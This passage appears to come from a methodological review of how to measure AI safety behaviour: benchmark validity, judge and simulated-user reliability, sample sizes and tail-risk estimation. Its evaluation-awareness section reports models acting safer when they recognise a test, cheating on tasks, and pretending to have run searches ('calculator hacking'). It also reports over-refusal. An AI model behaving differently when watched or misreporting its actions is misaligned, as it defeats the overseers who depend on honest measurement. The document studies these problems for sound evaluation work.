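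A test can be sound even if its scores correlate highly with capability. An agent that understands file systems better may delete fewer files by mistake, which is a real reduction in harm. But the team can't credit its safety training for the improvement until it has compared models of similar ability.

Two years later, Desai and colleagues found much the same problem in a larger set of benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to one another, although for privacy and unsafe behaviour the relation was negative. In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of a stereotype or poor reasoning, and it loses the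 same mark either way. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

The answer can also depend on how a team scores the test. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between general knowledge and balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on unsafe and harmless records. The correlation between general knowledge and success on harmless records alone was 0.16.

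Desai and colleagues found that models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which measure how often a model refuses harmless ones. A refusal score can therefore rise because a model has become more cautious about everything. A team that uses a refusal score should report an over-refusal score beside it, as well as checking it against general ability.

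### Separating models known to differ

For most behaviours, nobody knows a model's true failure rate, so evaluators deliberately create a difference in behaviour and check whether the test detects it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of check on the Anthropic tool of the same name, which builds behaviour evaluations automatically. A researcher describes a behaviour, and AI models then work out what to look for, invent scenarios, play the user and any software tools in each trial, and score the transcript from 1 to 10. A trial counts as showing the behaviour if it scores 7 or more.

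Gupta and colleagues first checked the judge by comparing scores from 11 AI judges with their own hand-labelled scores for 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most at the two ends of the scale, which is useful when a threshold turns scores into a yes or no. But there were only three or four transcripts per behaviour on average, too few to show that the judge is accurate for any particular one. The comparison also did not test reliability, meaning whether a judge would give the same transcript the same score twice.

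They then made ten altered versions of ordinary Claude models, each with hidden instructions to show a particular quirk. The AI models that ran and judged the trials did not see these instructions. In 50 trials of each model, Bloom clearly separated the altered version from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks.

The exception was self-promotion. Gupta and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one, so there was no difference to detect. A failed separation check can therefore mean either that the test is poor or that the two models behave alike, and the scores alone can't show which. Here the failed check also led them to a behaviour in the ordinary model that a team might want to target.

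Instructing a model to misbehave probably changes its behaviour more than an update from one version to the next does, so Bloom's success does not show that it could detect, for example, a fall in sycophancy from 9% to 7%. The result also depends on which AI plays the user. For one quirk, in which the model's replies become increasingly peppy, the altered and ordinary models differed by only about one point when GPT-5 played the user, and by about six points when other models did.

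A cheaper version of this check compares real models with a rule that involves no judgement at all. R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision, the share of records marked unsafe that really are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1. Its precision equals the share of unsafe records in the test, which is 0.527, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models had a lower F1, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. Balanced accuracy doesn't have this flaw, because it would give the program 0.5, the average of its accuracy on unsafe records (1) and safe records (0).

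### Predicting behaviour in real use

OpenAI has directly tested whether production evaluations, which replay the contexts of real conversations, predict a model's behaviour after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations from users who allow such use of their data, and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a message from the user and had an unreleased model write the next reply. AI judges then measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same judges measured the same behaviours in real traffic.

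The forecasts got the direction of change right for 12 of the 13 types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older tests, made of prompts on which earlier models had failed, got it right for seven of the 13. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

This correlation is limited evidence of the method's accuracy, because some misbehaviours are far more common than others and a forecast of no change would probably correlate well too. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their method with that forecast. Their method was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours but no more accurate on average. It did better on the 11 behaviours whose rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, with a smaller error for eight of them.

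The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, so the evaluation failed the prediction check for that behaviour. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

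The same judges assessed the replayed and the real conversations, so an error they made consistently would not show up as a bad forecast. Like monitoring, the method can miss very rare failures.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may alter what it does. Its effect on a score is easy to calculate:

measured failure rate = w × f₁ + (1 − w) × f₀.

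Here w is the share of trials in which the model believes it is being tested, f₁ is its failure rate when it believes this, and f₀ is its failure rate when it doesn't. Suppose f₁ is 2% and f₀ is 10%. If the model believes it is being tested in 80% of trials, the measured failure rate is 3.6%. If it believes this only 5% of the time in real use, its failure rate there is 9.6%. A difference in test awareness can also create an apparent improvement between models. An older model with the same f₁ and f₀ that believed it was being tested in only 40% of trials would have scored 6.8%, so the newer model would seem to fail about half as often even though neither underlying failure rate had changed.

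Models can recognise most tests when asked. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own trials, and it labelled as tests between 98.9% and 100% of those from ordinary evaluations, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Without being asked, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 26.8% of trials testing for scheming (covertly pursuing its own aims), compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

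Neither figure shows that awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. To show that, researchers have to change what the model believes. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness in 10–15% of behavioural audits, up from 1–3% for earlier models. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic suppressed the model's internal patterns associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. We would expect this if awareness had been improving its score, although suppressing such patterns may also change other things.

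*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a simpler experiment, which gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of trials, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice calls it very tentative. It does suggest that a test can overstate how well a model behaves much more for one version than for another.

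Models' awareness of being tested has already made some safety results hard to interpret. OpenAI trained its o3 model to reason about rules against scheming, and covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of trials. The company warned that the trained model's greater awareness of being tested might account for part of the fall. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of tests that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran on early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Apollo saw no extreme misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment from these preliminary tests.

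A test can also make models look worse than they are in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, then compared the results with roughly similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61.3% of trials when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions.

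A team therefore needs to know what a model believes about a test as well as how often it suspects one. Public reports do not always include this information. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic linked awareness to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

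Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that give a test away, but this is harder for agents because the files and services they used may have changed since. Williams and colleagues used an AI model to simulate the tool responses, then asked a second model to tell the real record from the simulated one. The second model wrongly picked the simulation in only 11.6% of cases at first. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulating model had the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Newer models may still detect inconsistencies that the second model missed, so a team has to repeat the comparison for each generation.

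## Does the measurement give the same result when it is repeated?

Suppose a team runs a sycophancy test twice on the same model and gets safety scores of 0.91 and 0.86. If the next version of the model scores 0.90, the team can't say whether training helped. It first has to find out why the two earlier scores differ, because running more trials helps if the model's answers vary by chance, but not if the team used a stricter judge the second time.

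### What can vary

At least six things can differ between uses of a test. A team can study each by changing it and keeping the rest the same.

| Source of variation | What to change | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Collect several answers to the same scenario | Everything else, including the model's settings |
| Wording | Rewrite the scenario without changing its meaning | Model, settings and judge |
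| Interface or tools | Present the same facts as a question, then as a task for an agent | Facts, model and settings |
| Simulated user | Replace the AI model that plays the user | Tested model, tasks and the user's instructions |
| Judge | Score the same saved transcripts again, with the same judge or another | Transcripts and rubric |
| Model version | Run the old and new versions side by side | Scenarios, simulated user and judge |

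A team often wants to measure a new version of the tested model, but a developer may also update the judge or the simulated user without the team noticing. Rescoring a fixed set of old transcripts from time to time will reveal a change in the judge. It also helps to record versions, as Anand (2026) did in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks with AI judges. Even with good records, a team may be unable to repeat an old test because developers retire models.

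### Random sampling and wording

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one of those words at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is, and at 0 the model always picks the most likely word. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four fairly small open models at four temperatures with five seeds each, which gave 20 answers per request from each model. An AI judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests received at least two different labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1.

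A request counted as flipped if even one of its 20 answers had a different label, so most flipped requests still had a clear majority label. Only 7–12% of requests had fewer than 16 answers with the same label. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable, which suggests that models' answers vary more where the line between harmful and harmless is unclear.

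Wording can change a model's decision even when random sampling doesn't. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, gave five models 370 harmful requests in a standard wording and four rewordings with the same meaning, all at temperature 0. The average share of unsafe answers stayed between 8% and 13% whatever the wording. But depending on the model, 5–13% of requests drew a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one of the others. Chance does not explain this, at least for the two models that received the standard wording five times, because none of their safe answers became unsafe. (Larsen did see labels change at temperature 0, perhaps because of the smaller models, the third label and a judge whose own verdicts varied.)

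The rewordings also made models refuse 6–18% of the harmless requests they had answered in the standard wording. Rewording therefore seems to make individual decisions to answer or refuse less predictable, rather than simply weakening a model's safety training.

How much this matters depends on what a team wants to know. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of requests in the standard wording, which estimates how often someone who asks once will get a harmful answer. For 27.8% of requests, at least one of the five wordings drew an unsafe answer. That figure is closer to what a persistent attacker could obtain, and it cannot fall as a team tries more wordings.

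### The same facts in another interface

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, tested whether a model responds to a safety-relevant fact in the same way when the form of the question changes. In one example, an agent is about to upload a file, and company policy either permits or forbids the upload. Everything else in the two versions is identical. They built 300 such pairs and presented them to six models through three interfaces:

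- In the verdict interface, the model says whether to allow or block the action.
- In the checkpoint interface, the model is the agent and must either take the action or stop.
- In the open interface, the model continues the task and may take the action, do something else or stop.

They then measured the model's sensitivity to the fact. For a verdict, this is

sensitivity = P(block | unsafe) − P(block | safe).

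In the other two interfaces, sensitivity is the probability of taking the action when it is safe minus the probability when it is unsafe. A sensitivity of 100 percentage points means the model always responded correctly to the changed fact, and 0 means the fact made no difference.

| Model | Verdict | Checkpoint | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
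| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |

Mistral and DeepSeek give similar results when asked only for a verdict, but very different results when they act. GLM blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions when asked for a verdict, but took 98.3% of them in the open interface.

Verdicts are easy to test, but no single correction would let them stand in for tests of actions in every model. Chen and colleagues separately varied how they framed the decision and which actions were available. Framing it as a checkpoint raised sensitivity in all six models, by between 8.4 and 29.3 points. Limiting the model to two choices raised sensitivity by 20.4 points for DeepSeek but lowered it by 6.3 for Gemma. Results also differ between interfaces partly because judging an action and taking it are different behaviours, so a team that wants agents to act safely has to test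 what they do.

### Simulated users

Tests of longer conversations often use an AI model to play the user. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) treats the simulated user as part of the measuring apparatus, since its replies affect the result. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues kept GPT-4o as a customer-service agent and changed only the model that played the customer. Averaged over three runs, the agent completed 67.0% of 115 retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer that changed the simulated customer between two tests could mistake a difference like this for an improvement in the agent.

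The choice of model to play the user affects some tests more than others. In Bloom, described earlier, it greatly affected how well the test detected one quirk. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on business tasks, success rates changed little when another model played the user. However, the simulated user broke the rules of the exercise in 4 of 50 tasks, for instance by approving several steps at once. Giving it more explicit instructions eliminated the problem.

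### Judges that disagree with themselves

To measure the judge's inconsistency separately from the model's, a team can have the judge score the same text more than once. Larsen found 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 7B had given five identical answers at temperature 0. For nine of these requests, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave the identical answers different labels. It did so for only one of 643 such requests to Llama 3.1 8B. A judge that is consistent on one model's answers may therefore be less consistent on another's.

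Judges are less stable when they have to choose between answers of similar quality. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of closely matched answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair went against its majority verdict, and for 28% of the pairs the figure was above 20%. The order of the two answers varied at random, so some of this inconsistency may reflect a preference for whichever came first. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent of three judges on a set of general chatbot questions gave the same judgement in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases.

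Average scores vary less between repeated measurements than single verdicts do, because random errors partly cancel. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, an AI judge scored samples of 200 answers ten times. The remaining uncertainty in the average scores was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as the gap between models ranked next to each other.

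A technical fault can also make a judge look perfectly consistent. In Anand's study, the service that passed requests to the judges stored earlier replies and returned them whenever it received the same request again. At first, 99.8% of the repeated scores were copies. Anand discovered this from the replies' identification numbers. Without them, Anand would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

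### Agreement between two judges

When a behaviour is rare, two judges can agree on most transcripts simply because both rarely flag anything. Suppose two judges each flag 10 of 100 transcripts as sycophantic, and both flag 5 of the same transcripts. Each judge then flags 5 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 85. They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 transcripts, so their raw agreement is 90%.

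Two judges who each flagged 10% of transcripts at random would agree on 82% of them, 1% because both flagged them and 81% because neither did. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement that the judges achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two judges had never flagged the same transcript, their raw agreement would still have been 80%, but kappa would have been −0.11.

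Kappa depends on how common the behaviour is. With raw agreement of 90%, two judges would have a kappa of 0.8 if each flagged half of the transcripts. A report of kappa should therefore include the number of transcripts that each judge flagged.

Larsen compared two judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, on about 35,000 answers. They agreed on 89.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.62. Many of the disagreements were about the answers that matter most for safety. Llama labelled 940 of the 2,915 answers that Claude labelled as full compliance as refusals. The tested models fully complied with 8.3% of requests according to Claude's labels and 5.6% according to Llama's, so the measured failure rate was about 50% higher with Claude as the judge.

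### Dividing the variance

Once a team has varied several of these sources, it can calculate how much each contributes to the uncertainty of a score. The usual measure is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, divide the variance of a model's average score into four parts:

variance = S/n + T/(nm) + R/(nmK) + (J/K) × (P − K)/(P − 1).

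The test has n scenarios, m trials per scenario and K judges drawn at random from a panel of P. S is the variance between scenarios, T is the variance between trials of the same scenario, and J is the variance from some judges being more lenient than others. R is the remaining variance, including a judge's own inconsistency. More scenarios reduce the first three parts, but only more judges reduce the last.

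Zhu and colleagues used a panel of five judges to estimate these quantities for GPT-5.2 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 general chatbot questions scored from 1 to 10. Their estimates were S = 0.634, T = 0.076, R = 0.564 and J = 0.339. A team can put these numbers into the formula to calculate what it would gain from each way of enlarging the test.

| Design | Scores needed from judges | Variance of the average score |
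|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios, 1 trial each, 1 judge | 80 | 0.355 |
| 160 scenarios, 1 trial each, 1 judge | 160 | 0.347 |
| 80 scenarios, 10 trials each, 1 judge | 800 | 0.348 |
| 80 scenarios, 1 trial each, 2 judges | 160 | 0.140 |
| 80 scenarios, 1 trial each, all 5 judges | 400 | 0.010 |
| 80 scenarios, 1 trial each, 5 judges taking turns | 80 | 0.016 |

About 95% of the variance here comes from the choice of judge, so doubling the scenarios or running ten times as many trials barely reduces it. Adding a second judge cuts it by more than half. *CyclicJudge* proposes the last design, in which five judges each score a fifth of the answers, so that lenient and strict judges balance out at no extra cost.

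In other tests, a team needs more scenarios if S is the largest part, and more trials if T is. It is better to run the extra trials on new scenarios than to repeat old ones, because new scenarios also reduce S/n. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) show in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* that this holds for any fixed number of trials until a team runs out of scenarios. Repeats are still needed to estimate T or the failure rate on one particular scenario.

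The formula describes one model's score. In a comparison of two models by the same judge, general leniency cancels out, and what remains is disagreement between judges about which model is better. Anand shows that this disagreement limits the reliability of a test with a single judge. As the number of scenarios grows, reliability approaches

V ÷ (V + D),

where V is the variance between models and D is the variance from judges' disagreement about them. For MT-Bench, this limit was 0.80 with six current judges and 0.60 when Anand added three others, one of them deliberately weak.

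A better scoring method can improve reliability as much as adding judges. On the same questions, Anand needed 18 judges to reach a reliability of 0.8 with a general rubric, but only three with MT-Bench's own instructions, ten-point scale and reference answers. Asking judges to compare two answers directly raised the reliability limit for one judge to 0.99. However, an answer won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first. A team can balance out this error by showing each pair in both orders.

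### An unreliable test or an inconsistent model?

A test can be reliable even when the model it measures is inconsistent. Suppose a model fails in 30% of identical trials and the judge labels every trial correctly. A single trial would be a poor guide to the model's behaviour, but if the test were repeated in batches of 1,000 trials, about 95% of batches would give a failure rate between 27% and 33%. Errors by the judge, however, can change the measured rate even when the model's behaviour has stayed the same.

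A team can separate the judge's variation from the model's by scoring saved transcripts again, which shows how much the judge varies, and then scoring new trials, which shows the combined variation. Larsen's check on identical answers is a version of this. At temperature 0, the label changed between seeds for 81 requests to Qwen 2.5 7B, and at least nine of those changes came from the judge alone.

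The intraclass correlation, or ICC, describes how consistent a model is on individual scenarios. It is the share of the variance that comes from differences between scenarios:

ICC = B ÷ (B + W),

where B is the variance between scenarios and W is the variance between trials of the same scenario. Consider two models that both fail in 30% of trials overall. The first has a 30% chance of failing on every scenario. Its scenarios do not differ, so B is 0 and its ICC is 0. The second always fails on 30% of the scenarios and never on the others, so W is 0 and its ICC is 1. A developer could list the scenarios on which the second model fails and train on them. With the first model there is no such list, and a user who receives a refusal may succeed by asking again.

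Mustahsan and colleagues ran AI agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a test that requires reasoning and the use of tools. They measured consistency with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between questions. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly with an ICC of 0.30, and GPT-5 answered 44.2% correctly with an ICC of 0.63. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC also rises. This rule seems too strict for failure rates. Suppose a model always fails on 30% of scenarios and never fails on the rest. If training gave it a 10% chance of failing on every scenario, its ICC would fall from 1 to 0, but it would fail only a third as often.

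The ICC depends on how much the scenarios differ, so it cannot be used to grade the test or the judge. Other reliability coefficients have the same limitation. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong and calculated KR-20, a common measure of whether the items on a checklist give consistent results. The coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. It was 0.5223 for a real AI judge and 0.5231 for a set of labels with no errors.

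### Repeatable results can be wrong

A program that labels every transcript "safe" gives the same result every time but never detects a failure. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore reports separately how often AI judges repeat their scores and how well those scores match human ratings.

Repeating a measurement does not remove errors that always go in the same direction. The real judge in Zhu's study decided whether short science answers made each point on a checklist. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing but overlooked only 0.1% of those that were present. Averaging more of its verdicts would give a more precise score that was still too high. Zhu could measure this error only because the correct labels were known.

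A simulated user can also give repeatable results that differ from those with real people. Seshadri and colleagues chose some tasks that the agent had failed in all five runs with a simulated customer. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at these tasks. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five simulated runs, it succeeded in only 39.0% of attempts with people. Chance may explain part of the gap, because the tasks were sorted by only five runs each.

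Making a test more repeatable can make it less valid. A team that always uses temperature 0, one wording and one simulated user will see little variation between repeats. But if the product runs at a higher temperature and its users phrase things differently, the test can miss the same failures every time.

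## How many trials does a trustworthy result need?

A measured failure rate is an estimate, and chance alone can shift it by several percentage points. Other sciences have standard methods for estimating the size of this error. Miller (2024) argued in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that research on model evaluations had largely ignored these methods, and set out formulas that several later papers build on.

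### Standard error and sample size

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. For a failure rate p measured in n independent trials,

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

With a failure rate of 30% and 100 trials, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from 21% to 39%. With 25 samples, the minimum in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, the standard error would be 9 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many trials.

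The formula is less accurate for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. Common software can calculate both.

To plan a comparison of two models, a team also has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a two-sided test at the 5% level, which reports a difference in 5% of cases where there is none, and a power of 80%, the probability of detecting a real change of the stated size. The number of independent trials for each model is then

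n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

For a fall from 30% to 20%, this gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 trials per model. A team that ran only 100 per model would miss the improvement more often than not. Smaller changes take many more trials to detect. A fall from 30% to 25% takes about 1,250 per model, and a fall from 9% to 7% takes about 2,900.

### Repeated trials of one scenario

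Good scenarios take time to write, so teams often run each one several times. These repeats are not independent, because they share whatever makes the scenario easy or hard. If a model almost always flatters a user who describes a particular quarrel, five trials of that scenario will probably produce five failures, but they reveal little about how it responds to other quarrels.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which repetition inflates the variance:

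design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of trials per scenario and ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between scenarios. With five trials per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. For the same precision, the team now needs 3 × 290 = 870 trials per model, spread over 174 scenarios. That is 116 fewer scenarios but three times as many trials. However many times the team repeats each scenario, it still needs at least 290 × 0.5 = 145 scenarios.

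This correction assumes that the team wants to generalise beyond the scenarios in the test. If it cares only about those scenarios, the differences between them are not a source of error. Repeating each scenario a few times also measures it more accurately. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, a single trial matched the majority verdict of 20 trials for 92.5% of requests, and the majority of three trials matched it for 95%.

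Scenarios that resemble one another cause the same problem as repeats. Miller found that correcting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard errors on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit when it calculates uncertainty.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) checked the design effect against real results. In a maths test built from templates, the scores of 100-problem samples had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. In the second case, the usual 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. The textbook formula underestimated the increase by 13–21% because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. After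 Qiu corrected for the limited supply, the typical prediction was almost exact.

### Testing both models on the same scenarios

If two versions of a model face different scenarios, one of them may get the harder set by chance. Giving both the same scenarios removes this source of error. Suppose that a team runs the old and new versions once on each of 100 scenarios. Both fail on 14, only the old one fails on 16, only the new one fails on 6, and neither fails on 64. The failure rates are 30% and 20% as before, but the variance of the difference on a scenario is now

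0.16 + 0.06 − 0.10² = 0.21,

compared with 0.21 + 0.16 = 0.37 for separate scenarios. The team needs about 165 scenarios instead of 290. To test whether such a difference is due to chance, it can use McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists for paired pass/fail results. The test ignores the scenarios on which the versions agree and compares the 16 with the 6.

Miller's formula for paired comparisons also covers repeated trials. With the same error rates as above, it becomes

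scenarios = 7.84 × [G + (W₁ + W₂) ÷ m] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

W₁ and W₂ are the two models' variances between trials of the same scenario. G measures how much the gap between the models' underlying failure rates varies from one scenario to another. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, half of each model's variance lies within scenarios, so W₁ is 0.105 and W₂ is 0.08. The three terms sum to 0.21, so G is 0.025.

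| Design | Scenarios per model | Trials per model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scenarios, one trial each | 290 | 290 |
| Separate scenarios, five trials each | 174 | 870 |
| Shared scenarios, one trial each | 165 | 165 |
| Shared scenarios, five trials each | 49 | 245 |

Repeating each scenario is much more worthwhile when the models are tested on the same scenarios, because most of the remaining error then comes from chance in their answers, which averaging reduces. Running five trials per scenario instead of one cuts the number of scenarios needed from 165 to 49 and raises the total number of trials by only about half.

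Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar pattern in real results. On a coding test with 164 questions, the gap between two typical models had to be about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing alone or averaging over repeated answers alone lowered this threshold to 8 points, and using both lowered it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests that score whether answers are correct, so the gain may be different for safety behaviours. It will be smaller if training helps in some scenarios and not in others, because that makes G larger.

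Teams often compare more than two models or behaviours at once. If a team tests 20 unrelated behaviours at the 5% level and none has changed, it still has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered methods to any number of models and corrects for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library that makes such corrections and calculates sample sizes.

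### When no failures appear

If a model never fails in a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. This wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty about the failure rate. A better approach is to find the highest failure rate that could plausibly produce no failures. A model with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)³⁰⁰ of completing 300 independent trials without failing. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 trials without a failure rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For n trials without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ n.

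In the earlier example of a model with 20,000 relevant conversations a day, a failure rate of 1% would mean 200 failures a day. A team would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials were ten repeats of 30 scenarios, they could provide as little information as 30 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 10%.

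The judge's errors matter more as failures become rarer. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe transcripts will flag about three in 300 even if the model never fails. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small set of human-labelled transcripts to estimate how often the judge misses failures and how often it wrongly flags safe transcripts. It then adjusts the threshold that the failure rate the judge reports has to meet.

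### Estimating tail risk

Tail risk is the probability of rare but serious outcomes. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed how much a single trial can miss. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once at temperature 0, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe.

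Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes too much compute for routine use. Angell and colleagues instead use importance sampling, which draws samples from a source where the rare event is common, then corrects the estimate for the change of source. Their method has four steps.

1. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity as it writes. For harmful requests, they partly remove a pattern associated with refusal. For sycophancy, they add a pattern associated with sycophantic answers.
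2. They keep this version close to the original by blending the two models' probabilities for each next word, and by letting the original take over after the first part of the answer. They tune these settings on a small share of the requests to make the estimates as stable as possible.
3. They sample answers from the unsafe version, and a judge marks each one as harmful or not.
4. They give each harmful answer a weight, its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of all answers sampled.

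Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's estimated rate of harmful answers is then 100 × (1 ÷ 2,000) ÷ 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If the team had drawn 500 answers from the original model instead, it would almost certainly have seen no failures.

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also tested the method on 20 leading questions for sycophancy and 20 for hallucination. It was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and it helped more with sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

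Wording had a very large effect on these probabilities. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. For the worst of 25 rewordings it was 28%. A team therefore needs estimates for many requests. If F is the share of requests whose risk is at or below some threshold, the probability that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is

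1 − Fⁿ.

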